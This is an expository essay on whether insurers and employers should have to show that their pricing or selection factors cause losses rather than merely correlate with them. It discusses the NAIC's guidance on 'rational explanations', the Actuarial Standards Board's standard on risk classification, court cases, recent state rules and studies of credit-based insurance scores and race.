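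An insurer may also have good reasons to charge people for risks that are not their fault. Fröhlich and Williamson distinguish being responsible for a risk from being held responsible for it, and give adverse selection as a reason to hold people responsible whether or not they are. They also report that insurers are moving from traits such as sex to data on behaviour, including recordings of how people drive. This answers the complaint that people are charged for traits they cannot control, but it does not meet a demand for causes, since an insurer may know only that people who drive in a certain way tend to crash more.

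### Reasons that people can use

A customer who knows why a price is high may be able to correct a mistake, challenge the factor or act to lower the price. None of this necessarily requires the factor to be a cause of risk. A customer can correct a mistake by proving that the insurer has the wrong address. The single woman in the Consumer Federation of America's test could have reduced her GEICO quote by $81 by marrying, even if marriage had no effect on her driving. She would need to know a cause only if she also wanted to reduce her risk.

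Under existing rules, people can receive a reason that explains nothing. Grimmelmann and Westreich, in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, cite the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which entitles people in the US to learn the main factors that lowered their credit score. The Act does not require those factors to be relevant or intelligible, so a company could comply by disclosing that the phase of the moon had lowered somebody's score. To rule this out, the law would have to require companies to explain how a factor relates to repayment, which is much more demanding than disclosure.

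### Whether causes last longer

Causes also tend to be more reliable than correlations when circumstances change, as the non-smoker discount illustrated. George Benston, an economist who defended pricing pensions by sex, agreed that a theory that could predict the effect of changed circumstances was preferable. But in a passage Simon quotes, he denied that such a theory was necessary "if past relationships have been stable and previous predictions accurate".

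Whether Benston was right depends on how far ahead an insurer has to predict. A company selling six-month car policies can find out fairly quickly if marital status stops predicting crashes, and change its prices. A pension plan that took contributions from a 30-year-old woman in 1980 relied on a forecast of death rates after 2015. If many more women had taken up smoking in the meantime, a forecast based on the past difference between the sexes would have been wrong. A planner who knew why men died younger could have anticipated the error.

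Reliability is thus a good reason for insurers to look for causes, particularly when contracts are long, but a weaker reason to think correlations unfair. Customers suffer if they go on paying a surcharge after a correlation has disappeared, but regularly checking the correlation against new claims would protect them, even if nobody ever found the cause.

### The defence of generalisation

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that there is no alternative to judging people by generalisations. Most pit bulls never attack anyone, but a town may reasonably restrict the breed if pit bulls are more dangerous than other dogs. American airlines had to retire their pilots at 60, although many pilots of that age could still fly safely. Individual medical tests would replace this crude generalisation with a finer one, because a doctor who sees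 a weak heart on a scan can predict trouble only from what happened to other people with similar scans.

Schauer does not defend every accurate generalisation. He thinks people tend to give race and ethnicity more weight than the evidence supports, which can be a reason to bar their use even where they have some predictive value. For most other factors, he would ask whether the generalisation is statistically sound and how difficult or expensive it would be to find a better one.

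Other writers go further and say that all evidence is ultimately statistical, including an eyewitness's word. Thomson replies that her distinction holds even if this is true. If a witness often mistakes other colours for red, we should be less confident that the cab looked red because it was red. Statistics about the witness therefore bear on a causal claim about this particular accident, while the number of red cabs in town does not. This is a good reply on behalf of courts, but it does not help a driver who objects to any use of averages. An insurer that priced only by proven causes would still charge each customer the average cost of a group.

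Requiring a cause also harms some people. Suppose that houses in one district have an expected fire loss of $500 a year, the same number of houses in another district have an expected loss of $100, and nobody knows why. If the law forbids insurers to use the district until someone finds the cause, they must charge everybody $300. If insurance is compulsory, each household in the safer district pays $200 more than its expected loss to subsidize the other district. If insurance is voluntary, adverse selection may leave the safer households uninsured and the riskier ones paying $500, the same as if insurers had been allowed to use the district.

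Real markets do not always unravel like this, partly because many people do not know how high their own risk is. Even in a stable market, the safer households can ask why they should pay extra because researchers have not yet explained the fires. The riskier households can reply that they have done nothing wrong either. Neither group caused the gap in knowledge, but a rule about causes determines which group pays for it.

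### When a real cause is still objectionable

Suppose a woman's partner has abused her. She is more likely than other women to die in the coming year, and leaving him may not reduce that risk, because women who leave are especially likely to be killed. The violence is a cause of the risk by almost any standard, so a life insurer that charged her more would satisfy a causal requirement. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that the insurer would still have a moral reason not to charge her more.

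In Hellman's terms, the insurer compounds an injustice. Its reason for acting is the abuse, or one of the abuse's immediate effects, and its action adds financial harm to what the victim has already suffered. Hellman treats this as a reason against acting that other reasons can outweigh. For example, someone whose partner has become violent after suffering abuse may leave, even though leaving adds to that partner's injuries. An insurer, by contrast, can spread the cost over all its customers. It may lose business if its competitors don't do the same, so Hellman thinks legislation may be necessary, and she notes that many states have passed it.

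Better data cannot remove this objection. An employer could improve its predictions by correcting ratings that biased managers had set too low for women. But if underfunded schools left an applicant without the skills for a job, a low score on the employer's test would be accurate, even though it resulted from that injustice.

Replacing one factor with another may not help either. Hellman imagines a Black man whose salary is low because employers have discriminated against him. A lender replaces salary with credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination may have damaged his credit and his health, and men on low salaries are less likely to marry, so all three new factors may also reflect past discrimination. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, Hellman uses this idea to explain why some policies with a disparate impact are wrong.

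To apply Hellman's principle, a lender still has to judge whether injustice caused the low salary or the poor credit. Hellman thinks that the best available evidence is enough, and that the reason the principle provides becomes weaker as the causal claim becomes less likely. This standard seems sensible for a principle that only adds a consideration, but an insurer could ask for the same leniency about its rating factors.

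It is also unclear how far the principle against compounding injustice extends. Hellman discusses a prisoner whose father and brother are also in prison, which is statistically associated with getting into trouble again. His family background may be a misfortune rather than an injustice, yet many people would hesitate to deny him parole because of it. Hellman leaves open whether compounding misfortune is also wrong. If it is, the principle would count against charging people more for almost any illness and come close to a general argument for solidarity.

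Simon's objection is mainly about how everyone else comes to see the people who pay more, and less about those people themselves. When a pension plan sorts workers by sex, it presents sex as a neutral division, like a difference in blood pressure. He thinks this strips the category of the political meaning that a history of male domination has given it. Feminists need women to see themselves as a group with a shared political cause, but the plan defines them statistically, by their average life expectancy. *The Puzzling Persistence of Gender Discrimination in Insurance*, a later essay published by the LPE Project, also examines the cultural meaning of insurers' classifications alongside their technical use.

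If Simon is right, proof that biology makes women live longer would not answer his objection, and might make the classification seem more neutral. But there is little evidence that insurance pricing makes inequalities seem neutral. Simon admits that no regression could prove it, and the pension case doesn't fit his argument well, because women saw the classification as political and sued. Insurance pricing may hide some inequalities while giving people an unusually clear opportunity to argue about others.

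### Making the decision-maker explain

The law professor Grimmelmann and the epidemiologist Westreich propose a compromise in which only those whose models disadvantage a protected group must give a causal explanation. They set out the idea in a fictional court judgment about the police department of Zootopia, a city of talking animals where the law treats species as race. The department has trained a model on its personnel files, with species removed, to predict how well applicants will perform, but nobody can explain why the model works. The department used to hire carnivores and herbivores in proportion to their numbers, but since adopting the model it has hired almost only carnivores.

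Four officers represent the whole of the department's data.

| Officer | Diet | Model's score | Actual performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 100 | 50 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 150 | 100 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 100 | 150 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 150 | 200 |

Officers with higher scores perform better on average, so the model predicts performance. But each score is just the average for the officer's group, so it gives no information beyond what the officer eats. With a pass mark of 120, the department would hire Bert and reject Charles, even though Charles performs better.

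Under the proposal, once rejected applicants show a disparate impact, the employer must explain why its scores are related to performance. The link between running speed and catching suspects is easy to explain. The model also gives extra points to applicants who prefer a certain pop song, which is harder to justify. If the department could show that upbeat music makes officers exercise more, the preference would be a legitimate factor. If motivated officers merely happen to like upbeat music, the department has at least learned that it should measure motivation. Grimmelmann and Westreich place the burden on the employer because it has the data and controls the model. They also want to avoid a rule that depends on what an employer knows, since that would reward employers for not investigating.

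California's insurers would struggle to satisfy a similar rule, because they would have to justify the disparate impact of surcharges on unmarried drivers without knowing why marital status predicts crashes. The lack of an explanation would count against the insurers rather than the drivers.

However, one can detect the proxy in the Zootopia model without a causal explanation, by checking whether the model predicts performance within each group, as mileage predicts claims among men and among women. It does not, because it gives all herbivores one score and all carnivores another. This test requires data on species but no theory of policing, and it is harder to pass with an invented story about music. A causal explanation has other advantages, such as helping the department improve its model.

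The proposal also depends on knowing which explanations involve the protected trait. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* calls the definition of a racial proxy "far from obvious". If social patterns are part of what race is, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue they are for sex, then an explanation based on an applicant's neighbourhood may also be based on race.

The rule would apply only to models produced by an algorithm. Grimmelmann and Westreich reason that people who design a selection procedure themselves can explain it. But while an interviewer can usually give a reason for preferring a candidate, that reason may be false or incomplete. The rule might therefore lead an employer to replace a model it cannot explain with interviewers who explain their choices fluently but choose worse candidates.

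A good explanation would not satisfy Hellman either. The department would pass the test if it showed that herbivores failed because they lacked skills that police work requires. But if they lacked those skills because the city had underfunded their schools, the explanation would show how rejecting them compounds that injustice.

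## What actuaries and insurance regulators ask for

The professional standard for American actuaries explicitly exempts them from showing that a rating factor causes losses. Since 2020, though, guidance for state regulators has encouraged them to ask insurers for a "rational explanation", which is more than a correlation but less than a proven cause. Grimmelmann and Westreich would demand an explanation only from a decision-maker whose model disadvantages a protected group. The regulators' request covers every factor in a pricing model, but an insurer that cannot answer it does not necessarily have to stop using the factor.

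### The actuaries' standard

The Actuarial Standards Board, which sets professional rules for actuaries in the United States, adopted its standard on risk classification, Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12, in 1989 and revised it in 2005. Under the 2005 text, as quoted by the American Academy of Actuaries, actuaries should select characteristics "related to expected outcomes". They can demonstrate the relationship by showing that actual or reasonably anticipated experience "correlates to the risk characteristic", and they need not establish cause and effect.

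In September 2023 the Actuarial Standards Board approved a draft revision of its standard *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* for public comment. Under the draft, an actuary should have a rational explanation that the link between a factor and the risk is "not obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary", but still need not demonstrate that the link is causal. If star signs correlated with claims, the standard's 2005 wording would treat that as a demonstrated relationship. The draft would also require the actuary to explain why star signs should correlate with claims.

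The draft adds that whether a factor is appropriate may depend on "societal, regulatory, and industry practices". Barry and Charpentier had made a similar observation about how disputes over classification turn out. The draft turns it into guidance for actuaries, who could follow it by dropping an accurate factor that the public no longer tolerates.

The draft is permissive in one respect, since actuaries who lack clear evidence of a consistent relationship may use professional judgement to select factors. A company insuring a new kind of vehicle needs some of this freedom because it has no claims to analyse. But it would also let actuaries use a good explanation to make up for a weak correlation, when the point of asking for an explanation was to demand more than a correlation.

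The Actuarial Standards Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the revision as still in development, so the rule in force at the end of 2025 still required only a correlation.

### What a reviewer asks about a pricing model

The draft's wording closely follows that of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their work. An NAIC task force adopted *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* in September 2020, and the full association adopted it in April 2021. The guide is for officials who must approve or examine car and home insurance prices, often without an actuary on staff.

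These officials used to see factors analysed one at a time, which made it fairly easy to relate each factor to costs. Most insurers now use a generalised linear model, which estimates the effects of all the factors together. If *Y* is a customer's cost and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the factors, the model has the form

g(E[*Y*]) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

The function g is often a logarithm, in which case each coefficient β corresponds to a multiplier of e<sup>β</sup>. If the coefficient for being single were 0.10, for example, a single driver would pay e<sup>0.10</sup>, or about 1.105, times as much as a driver who is not single but is alike in every other factor in the model. The official can see that single drivers would pay 10.5 per cent more, but cannot tell from the equation why they cost more to insure.

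The NAIC sorts a reviewer's questions into four levels. Level 1 questions start every review and cover the model's basic structure and data. If the insurer bought outside data, the reviewer should ask how it checked that the data are accurate and have no obvious correlation with protected classes. At level 2, which applies to all but the simplest models, the reviewer might ask whether nationwide data are appropriate for a particular state. The NAIC suggests, for example, checking that insurers use hurricane data only where hurricanes can occur. The reviewer goes on to level 3 if the answers leave concerns unresolved, and to level 4 if those concerns are serious. At level 4, the reviewer might request the insurer's original, uncleaned data.

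The reviewer should also obtain a rational explanation for each variable. The American Academy of Actuaries reproduces the definition, which is "a plausible narrative" connecting the variable with real circumstances or behaviour that contribute to the risk, in terms that an educated layperson can readily understand. The explanation must go beyond correlation and account for the direction of the effect, so an insurer must explain why more of something should mean higher losses rather than lower ones. Proof of causation is "neither practical nor expected". The guide gives the example of an insurer that uses murder or theft figures to predict wind damage to houses. That insurer should provide support for the variables and explain how crime is related to wind damage.

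If the insurer has no explanation, the NAIC says only that "greater scrutiny may be appropriate". The guide does not tell states to reject the variable, and it could not, because each state applies its own law. It has reviewers ask for an explanation but gives them no criteria for judging one. The NAIC leaves the hardest issue to possible later guidance, for which its listed topics include the importance of causality as against correlation and help for regulators who seek "a causal or rational explanation".

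The NAIC says it wants explanations because they help a regulator defend an approved factor to a consumer, a legislator or the media, and because they increase confidence that a correlation is not spurious, temporary or confined to one set of data. An explanation can serve one purpose well and the other badly. For example, it may satisfy a journalist but be false. A correlation may also be real and lasting even though nobody can explain it.

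It is difficult to find out how widely states apply the test. The NAIC's *Model Review Manual* (2025) describes how NAIC staff examine models for states that have signed an agreement with it, a service initially based on the 2020 guide. The staff do not recommend accepting or rejecting any variable, and they do not test for correlation with unlawful characteristics or for disparate impact. The state decides whether the model complies with its law. The NAIC does not publish a list of the states that have signed, and signing is weak evidence that a state applies the test, since some sign only as a precaution in case their own expert resigns. The NAIC's reports are confidential to regulators. Outsiders therefore cannot count how often an insurer has failed to explain a factor, or learn what happened next, even though the test is meant to produce explanations that customers can follow.

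### The insurers' objection

Insurers opposed the guide while it was still a draft. In March 2020 the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) objected that it added a causation requirement to state laws that require only predictive accuracy. NAMIC quoted a passage in which regulators asked modellers to document their "basic, causal understanding" of how variables relate to risk. It also argued that such a general standard needed a formal rule-making process, and that legislatures, not regulators, should decide which accurate factors are unacceptable. In July a national organisation of state insurance legislators passed a resolution calling part of the draft an improper intrusion on their authority. The Consumer Federation of America (2020) replied that the legislators' organisation was funded by insurers and that its model laws always matched what the industry wanted.

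Nat Shapo, an insurance lawyer and former regulator, set out the legal argument more fully in *Principles of State Insurance Unfair Discrimination Law* (2020). Most state laws against unfair discrimination date from after 1945, when Congress left insurance to the states on condition that they regulate it. According to Shapo, these laws require prices to follow expected costs, and legislatures then ban particular factors, such as race, that they consider socially unacceptable. On his reading, regulators may not also ask whether a factor is a cause or has a disparate impact. Slides from the NAIC (2024) similarly describe the bans as imposed "without regard to actuarial soundness".

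Shapo's most persuasive example is the accident record. He quotes a 2002 report in which the American Academy of Actuaries pointed out that past accidents do not cause future ones. They predict future accidents because people who have crashed before are, as a group, more likely to crash again. A rule that allowed only causes would therefore seem to forbid using the accident record, which critics of insurance pricing often treat as the ideal factor. However, the example does not count against requiring a rational explanation, since anybody can see why a person who has crashed three times might be a worse driver than one who never has.

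The main case on the insurers' side is a Florida appeal from 1983. After a petition from Dade County, the state's insurance department had adopted a rule barring car insurers from pricing by sex, marital status or school grades. The statute said insurers must not "unfairly discriminate solely on the basis of" those factors or age. The department argued that a factor is unfair unless it has a causal connection with expected losses, and that these three had none. It also objected that the three factors misclassified many people who were unlike the average member of their group.

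The department lost two to one. Judge Larry Smith's majority opinion in *State, Dept. of Ins. v. Ins. Services Office* (1983) rested mainly on the history of the statute. The legislature had considered banning the factors and decided not to, so the department could not impose a ban by rule. The majority also rejected the causal argument, because the evidence showed that the factors made prices more accurate, the department's own chief actuary had equated fairness with accuracy, and the department had no new facts to justify changing its position. The dissenting judge counted twelve permissible readings of the statute and thought the department could choose one that included ordinary ideas of fairness.

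NAMIC's quotation makes this judgment sound broader than it is. NAMIC says that courts judge "the equitableness of a rating factor by its predictive accuracy". In the opinion, those words describe the department's own past practice, although the majority inferred that the legislature had approved of it. The case is good authority that a regulator cannot ban a factor by reading a causal requirement into a statute like Florida's. It is much weaker authority against a regulator who only asks for an explanation.

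Shapo cites several other decisions. A Kentucky court held in 1964 that premiums must be "correlated to loss experience". Maryland's highest court defined unfair discrimination in 1997 as treating people in the same class differently for reasons other than actuarial risk. Courts in Oregon and Massachusetts drew a similar line between fair and unfair discrimination. The passages he quotes support his view that the law's basic standard is statistical, but none of them concerns an insurer that had shown a correlation and then refused to explain it.

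His historical evidence is more awkward for the NAIC. In the 1970s the association voted down a task force's recommendation to judge classifications by criteria that included causality and social acceptability. In 1996 it told the Supreme Court that the disparate impact approach would overthrow state insurance laws. By August 2020 it was advising companies that use AI to avoid proxy discrimination. The NAIC is entitled to change its position, but insurers can fairly say that the statutes had not changed.

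### The consumer advocates' objection

The Center for Economic Justice (2020), a consumer advocacy group, had nearly the opposite complaint. It argued that insurers and regulators who test only for correlation with losses let proxies for race through. One of its examples is a score, sold to insurers by the credit bureau TransUnion, based on court records of criminal and traffic violations, including tickets that a court later dismissed. The group quotes a federal investigation of Ferguson, Missouri, which found that Black people made up 67 per cent of the population but 85 per cent of drivers whom the police stopped and 90 per cent of people who received citations. The investigators concluded that differences in how often people broke the law could not explain these disparities.

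The violation score would easily pass the rational explanation test, because any layperson can understand why people who break traffic laws are likely to crash more often. But if the police ticket Black drivers for conduct they overlook in others, the score also reflects the driver's race. The figures from Ferguson show that a sensible explanation of why a factor predicts losses may be true but incomplete. They describe only one town, however, and do not measure how much uneven ticketing affects the score's predictions.

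To find the missing part, the group would add race to the model while the insurer is building it. With *R* equal to 1 for Black customers and 0 for everyone else, the model becomes

*Y* = b₀ + b₁*X*₁ + b₂*X*₂ + b₃*X*₃ + b₄*R* + e

where e is the part of the cost that the model leaves unexplained. If *X*₁ had predicted losses only by identifying Black customers, its coefficient b₁ would now fall to zero. If it predicted losses for other reasons as well, b₁ would shrink but not disappear. The insurer would then remove *R* before using the model to set prices. Insurers already do something similar when they include a variable for each state in a national model, so that differences between states' laws do not distort the other coefficients.

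In a simple model like this one, replacing *R* with its average over all customers gives the same price as the correction by Lindholm and colleagues, so it has the same limitation. The Center for Economic Justice treats disparate impact and proxy discrimination as the same thing, but its method removes only proxy effects. If Black customers in some city drove further on average, they would still pay more.

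Insurers reject this approach too. NAMIC's *Big Data Artificial Intelligence Dispelling Five Common Myths* (2025) lists as myths the ideas that the law should prohibit disparate impact and that a common method of estimating customers' race is useful for detecting bias. More recently, NAMIC defended existing rating factors by arguing that insurers have proved these factors "correlate with the risk". That answers the charge that the factors are inaccurate, but the Center for Economic Justice does not allege that.

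### Whether an explanation screens out bad correlations

The American Academy of Actuaries supports rational explanations as a bridge between correlation and proof of causation, but it warns that they are open to subjective interpretation. It wants regulators and insurers to agree on "clear, concrete, and actionable" criteria. Without them, one state might accept an explanation that another rejects, and an insurer could not tell in advance which factors it could defend.

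A deeper problem is that plausible explanations are easy to find. The more often people can explain a correlation that is due to chance, the less the test achieves. The academy notes that a model may consider hundreds or thousands of variables. Suppose an insurer examines 1,000, of which 50 predict losses. Its statistical test detects 80 per cent of the real predictors and lets through 5 per cent of the other variables. Of the variables that pass, reviewers accept an explanation for 90 per cent of the real predictors and half of the chance correlations.

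| Checks applied | Real predictors that pass | Chance correlations that pass | Share due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | 40 | 47.5 | 54% |
| Statistical test, then an explanation | 36 | 23.8 | 40% |
| Statistical test, repeated on new data | 32 | 2.4 | 7% |

On these assumptions, asking for an explanation helps a little, but repeating the test helps far more. If insurers could also invent explanations for 90 per cent of the chance correlations, asking for them would not help at all. The academy also recommends testing models on data that the modellers set aside, preferably from a later period, and this eliminates chance correlations better than asking for an explanation does.

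A correlation that lasts because of a common cause will also appear in new data, so an explanation can be valuable here if somebody tests it. The insurer that predicts wind damage from crime might explain that houses in high-crime areas tend to have older roofs. Suppose that houses with old roofs cost $300 a year in wind claims and others cost $100, and that 60 per cent of houses in high-crime areas have old roofs, compared with 20 per cent elsewhere. The average cost is then $220 in high-crime areas and $140 elsewhere. The explanation is true, but if the insurer charges these averages, a homeowner in a high-crime area whose roof is not old pays $220 a year to cover expected claims of $100.

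The insurer can check this explanation by adding the age of the roof to its model. If roofs account for the difference, crime should then stop predicting wind damage. The academy illustrates this kind of check with data on European countries, where the number of breeding storks had a correlation of 0.62 with the number of births. Storks no longer helped to predict births once the analysis took account of each country's size. An insurer that found the same pattern with roofs could drop crime from the model and base its price on the age of the roof instead.

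A real discussion in an NAIC working group on AI went much the same way. Shapo recounts that the group's chair argued in 2020 that pricing by the age of a house could disadvantage minority communities, and that regulators should press insurers to use the condition of the roof or wiring instead. Shapo objected that an open-ended power to demand "a better alternative" to any accurate factor would be too subjective. Customers would also have to pay for roof inspections. But the chair's suggestion would put an insurer's explanation about old roofs to use, because regulators would press the insurer to price by roof condition. Under the 2020 guide, a reviewer can accept that explanation and let the insurer go on charging for crime.

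The requirement to explain the direction of an effect could also be stricter. Marriage, for example, could plausibly raise or lower claims, so an insurer that writes its explanation after seeing the claims can pick the one that fits. If it had to predict the direction beforehand, it would sometimes be wrong, and its correct predictions would be stronger evidence for its explanations.

So the test, as regulators now apply it, probably excludes few factors other than those that are embarrassing to defend in public. A stricter test would raise prices for some safer customers, as in the example of the two districts with unexplained fires.

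### Colorado, New York and Missouri

When Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169 was introduced in March 2021, it would have required insurers to show that outside data, algorithms and predictive models had a direct causal relationship to losses. Legislators removed the requirement before the governor signed the bill in July. The American Academy of Actuaries said that such a rule could have effectively barred all outside data and predictive models, and that a causal standard might even end discounts for taking a driving course. The word "direct" would have made the standard harder to meet, since even mileage causes crashes only indirectly.

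The enacted law instead prohibits unfair discrimination by race, sex, disability and several other traits, based on results. Its definition covers the use of outside data, or models built on them, that correlate with a protected trait and lead to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group, beyond what a reasonable correlation with losses and costs would support. Suppose an insurer uses a model to charge one group $50 a year more than everyone else, and the group's higher losses account for $35. The remaining $15 would be the problem, whatever caused the higher losses. Legislators replaced a requirement to show causes with a comparison between two correlations, although "reasonable" leaves nearly as much to judgement as "rational" does.

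In 2023 the state's insurance division issued detailed rules requiring life insurers to set up systems for overseeing and testing their use of outside data. It extended these rules to private car insurance and health plans in 2025. A draft rule from 2023 would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums between groups. NAMIC considers this kind of estimate useless for detecting bias.

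In July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services issued a circular letter on the use of AI and outside consumer data in insurance underwriting and pricing. It says insurers should be able to show a clear, statistically significant and rational relationship between their variables and the risk. They should also check whether the model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, they should look for a legitimate explanation and then search for a less discriminatory alternative. An insurer that explained its crime variable by the age of roofs would therefore have to consider pricing by roof age instead. California's requirement of a "substantial relationship" to the risk of loss does not include a search for alternatives.

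An earlier New York rule suggests that the burden of proof can matter more than the exact standard. The Center for Economic Justice reports that the state allowed car insurers to price by education and occupation only if they could show that this did not unfairly discriminate against protected classes, and that insurers then stopped using both. They may have been unable to show it or decided that the factors were not worth the trouble. Simpson (2026) reports in *New York Finalizes Rule Requiring Prior Approval of Auto Rate Increases* that private car insurers there will need approval for any rate increase, which will give the regulator more occasions to ask questions before customers pay.

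*Missouri targets not-at-fault surcharges in auto rate overhaul* (Romero, 2026) reports that the state wants insurers to provide actuarial justification for all car insurance rates by 2028. Under the 2005 professional standard, a correlation with expected costs would be enough. But the same package would ban surcharges on drivers for accidents that were not their fault. Such accidents may well predict future claims, for instance because they happen more often to people who drive a lot on crowded roads. Even so, a driver hit while waiting at a red light is likely to feel that the accident doesn't reflect on them. Missouri proposes to act by rule, as Florida's insurance department did, so if insurers challenge the ban, its survival may depend less on the claims data than on what the state's legislature has authorised.

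## Credit scores in car insurance and what the public accepts

For about thirty years, American regulators have asked car insurers why a customer's credit history predicts insurance claims. The prediction is reliable, but nobody has established why.

A credit-based insurance score is a number that summarises a person's borrowing record. The Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a report ordered by Congress, lists the usual factors: late payments and bankruptcies, how close the person is to their credit limits, recent applications for credit, the age of the accounts and the types of credit used. Lenders use similar scores to predict whether people will repay, but insurers use theirs to predict how much people will claim, not whether they will pay their premiums.

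To build a score, a company starts with old policies whose losses it knows. It looks up what each customer's credit file contained when the policy began, then searches for the combination of entries that best predicts the outcome, usually the loss ratio, which is the claims an insurer pays divided by the premiums it receives. If two groups of customers each pay $1,000 a year on average, and one group claims $800 on average and the other $600, their loss ratios are 0.8 and 0.6. Premiums already reflect age, driving record and other factors, so the difference suggests that the credit file contains information that those factors don't capture. This inference holds only if the company priced those factors correctly.

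The sociologist Kiviat (2019) recounts in *Credit Scoring in the United States* that nineteenth-century credit bureaus asked around about people's drinking and gambling. Scores based only on a bureau's records of borrowing came much later, and they leave out income and occupation. Kiviat argues that this helped people to think of a score as a record of how someone behaves rather than where they stand in society. The dispute in insurance is largely about whether that view is correct.

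### How well the scores predict claims

The Texas legislature ordered one of the first large public studies, the Texas Department of Insurance's *Use of Credit Information by Insurers in Texas* (2004). It covered about 2 million car and home policies from six groups of insurers, mostly from 2001. Customers with worse scores claimed more. With everything else held constant, a customer's score could change the rate by as little as 11 per cent at one insurer and as much as 400 per cent at another, although few customers paid the highest rates.

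These results did not show whether the scores added information beyond the other factors insurers already used. A month later, the state's insurance commissioner, Jose Montemayor (2005), sent the legislature the second part of the study, which accounted for territory, driving record, age, sex, marital status and other common rating factors. The 10% of customers with the worst scores typically still had 1.5 to 2 times the claims of the 10% with the best. In car liability insurance, the score was about as useful as territory or driving record.

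The Federal Trade Commission reached similar results with national data. Five insurers with a combined 27 per cent of the market supplied records of policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001. The commission's economists divided customers into ten equal groups by score. Under property damage liability cover, which pays for damage that customers do to other people's cars and property, insurers paid out nearly twice as much for the lowest-scoring group as for the highest. When the economists adjusted for other risk factors, the ratio was 1.7. But even the lowest-scoring group made only 12 collision claims a year for every 100 cars, so a low score is weak evidence that any particular person will make a claim.

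The commission also estimated that adding credit scores to the other rating factors lowered predicted costs for 59 per cent of customers, by a median of 13 per cent, and raised them for the other 41 per cent, by a median of 16 per cent. Most customers therefore stood to gain from scoring, which has mattered a good deal in the politics of banning it.

Both studies cover drivers from about 2001, and there is some evidence that an individual's score goes out of date. When the commission looked at claims in the six months after its main period, the old scores were much more weakly related to collision claims, but they predicted comprehensive claims (for theft, fire and similar losses) about as well as before.

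### Whether the scores stand in for race

Montemayor at first suspected that credit scores were a surrogate for some factor that insurers could not lawfully use. He dropped that suspicion when the scores still predicted claims alongside other rating factors, but his conclusion did not follow, because race was not among those factors. The Texas analysis could show that scores were not merely standing in for territory or driving record, but not whether they were standing in for race. Montemayor also pointed out that a score is not a precise indicator of anyone's race, but that is true of almost every proxy.

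The Federal Trade Commission did include race, using Social Security records. The table gives each group's median score as a percentile of all customers' scores and the change in the group's average predicted cost when insurers use scores.

| Group | Median score (percentile) | Change in predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic white | 54th | −1.6% |
| Asian | 52nd | −4.9% |
| Hispanic | 32nd | +4.2% |
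| African American | 23rd | +10.0% |

Differences in age, sex and neighbourhood income explained little of the gap in scores. Controlling for them raised the median African American score only from the 23rd percentile to the 27th.

The commission then controlled for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to remove any proxy effect. The increase for African Americans fell from 10 per cent to 8.9 per cent, and for Hispanics from 4.2 to 3.5 per cent. Scores also predicted claims within each group. On these figures, about a tenth of the extra cost that scoring assigned to African Americans was a proxy effect, and the rest was disparate impact that removing proxies does not eliminate.

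The proxy effect was small for property damage cover, for example, because Black and white customers with similar risk factors had similar claims, which left little difference for a score to reflect. But insurers paid out 48 per cent more for Black customers on bodily injury cover and 43 per cent more on collision cover, and the scores could partly reflect those differences.

One of the five commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented. She distrusted "the integrity of the underlying data set" and thought the method fell short of the commission's usual standard, according to insideARM, a trade news site for debt collectors. Insurers had supplied the policy data for an earlier study that their trade associations paid for. This is a good reason to repeat the analysis with independently collected data, but Texas had found much the same relationship between scores and claims using data that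 insurers were required to produce.

Consumer groups objected mainly to the lack of an explanation for the link between credit scores and losses. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) argued that if insurers need not show why a factor is connected to losses, they could price by hair colour. The commission had looked for an explanation but concluded that it had too little evidence to choose between the possible ones.

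### Careful people or poor people

Insurers usually say that some people are careful in everything they do. They pay bills on time, maintain their cars and stop at red lights. The diagram is that of a common cause:

good credit ← carefulness → fewer claims

Patrick Brockett and Linda Golden offered a scientific basis for this idea in a 2007 article, which the Federal Trade Commission summarises. They reviewed research suggesting that biological and psychological traits affect how much risk people take with money and when driving. However, many of the psychological studies they relied on linked a trait only to financial behaviour or only to driving, and the two groups of studies had different participants. To confirm the theory, researchers would need to measure the trait, credit record and driving of the same people.

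The rival explanation is about money. Jay Bradford, the insurance commissioner of Arkansas, told a regulators' hearing in 2009 that people with higher incomes choose higher deductibles (the part of a loss that the customer pays), and that their brokers advise them not to claim for $400 to $700 of damage. Someone on the minimum wage has to claim. On this account, low-scoring customers may drive as safely as anyone else:

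poor credit ← low income → more claims for the same accidents

Insurers' data record claims, not accidents. In 2010 Congressman Al Green repeatedly asked a panel of witnesses whether credit scores predict accidents. One witness eventually replied that they had seen no study showing that the scores do.

The two explanations predict different claim sizes. Suppose each of two groups of 100 drivers has ten accidents a year, five costing $600 and five costing $5,000. The poorer group claims for all ten, and the richer group claims only for the five serious ones. This example leaves out deductibles for simplicity.

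| | Poorer group | Richer group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Average claim | $2,800 | $5,000 | 0.56 |
| Total paid | $28,000 | $25,000 | 1.12 |

The Federal Trade Commission found that the average claim was about the same size at every level of credit score, except under comprehensive cover, where low-scoring customers had larger claims, possibly because thieves stole their cars more often. If small claims were the main explanation, the Commission would have found that low-scoring customers made many more claims, but that their average claim was much smaller and they cost insurers only slightly more in total.

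Liability claims are also hard to reconcile with Bradford's account, because the other driver usually demands payment. A rich driver may settle privately to keep an accident off the record, but cannot just ignore the damage. Yet scores predicted liability claims in both the Texas and the national data. The small claims that richer people don't file are therefore probably a minor part of the explanation, unless low-scoring customers also have enough serious crashes to hide the pattern.

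Darcy Steeg Morris, Daniel Schwarcz and Joshua Teitelbaum tested income directly in a 2017 study. They had the incomes of individual households insured by one American company, whereas the earlier Texas and federal studies had only neighbourhood averages. They reported that credit scores did not act as a proxy for income in predicting car claims, which makes the second diagram less likely to be correct. But income is an imperfect measure of whether a family can pay for a repair, because a household may earn a good salary and have no savings.

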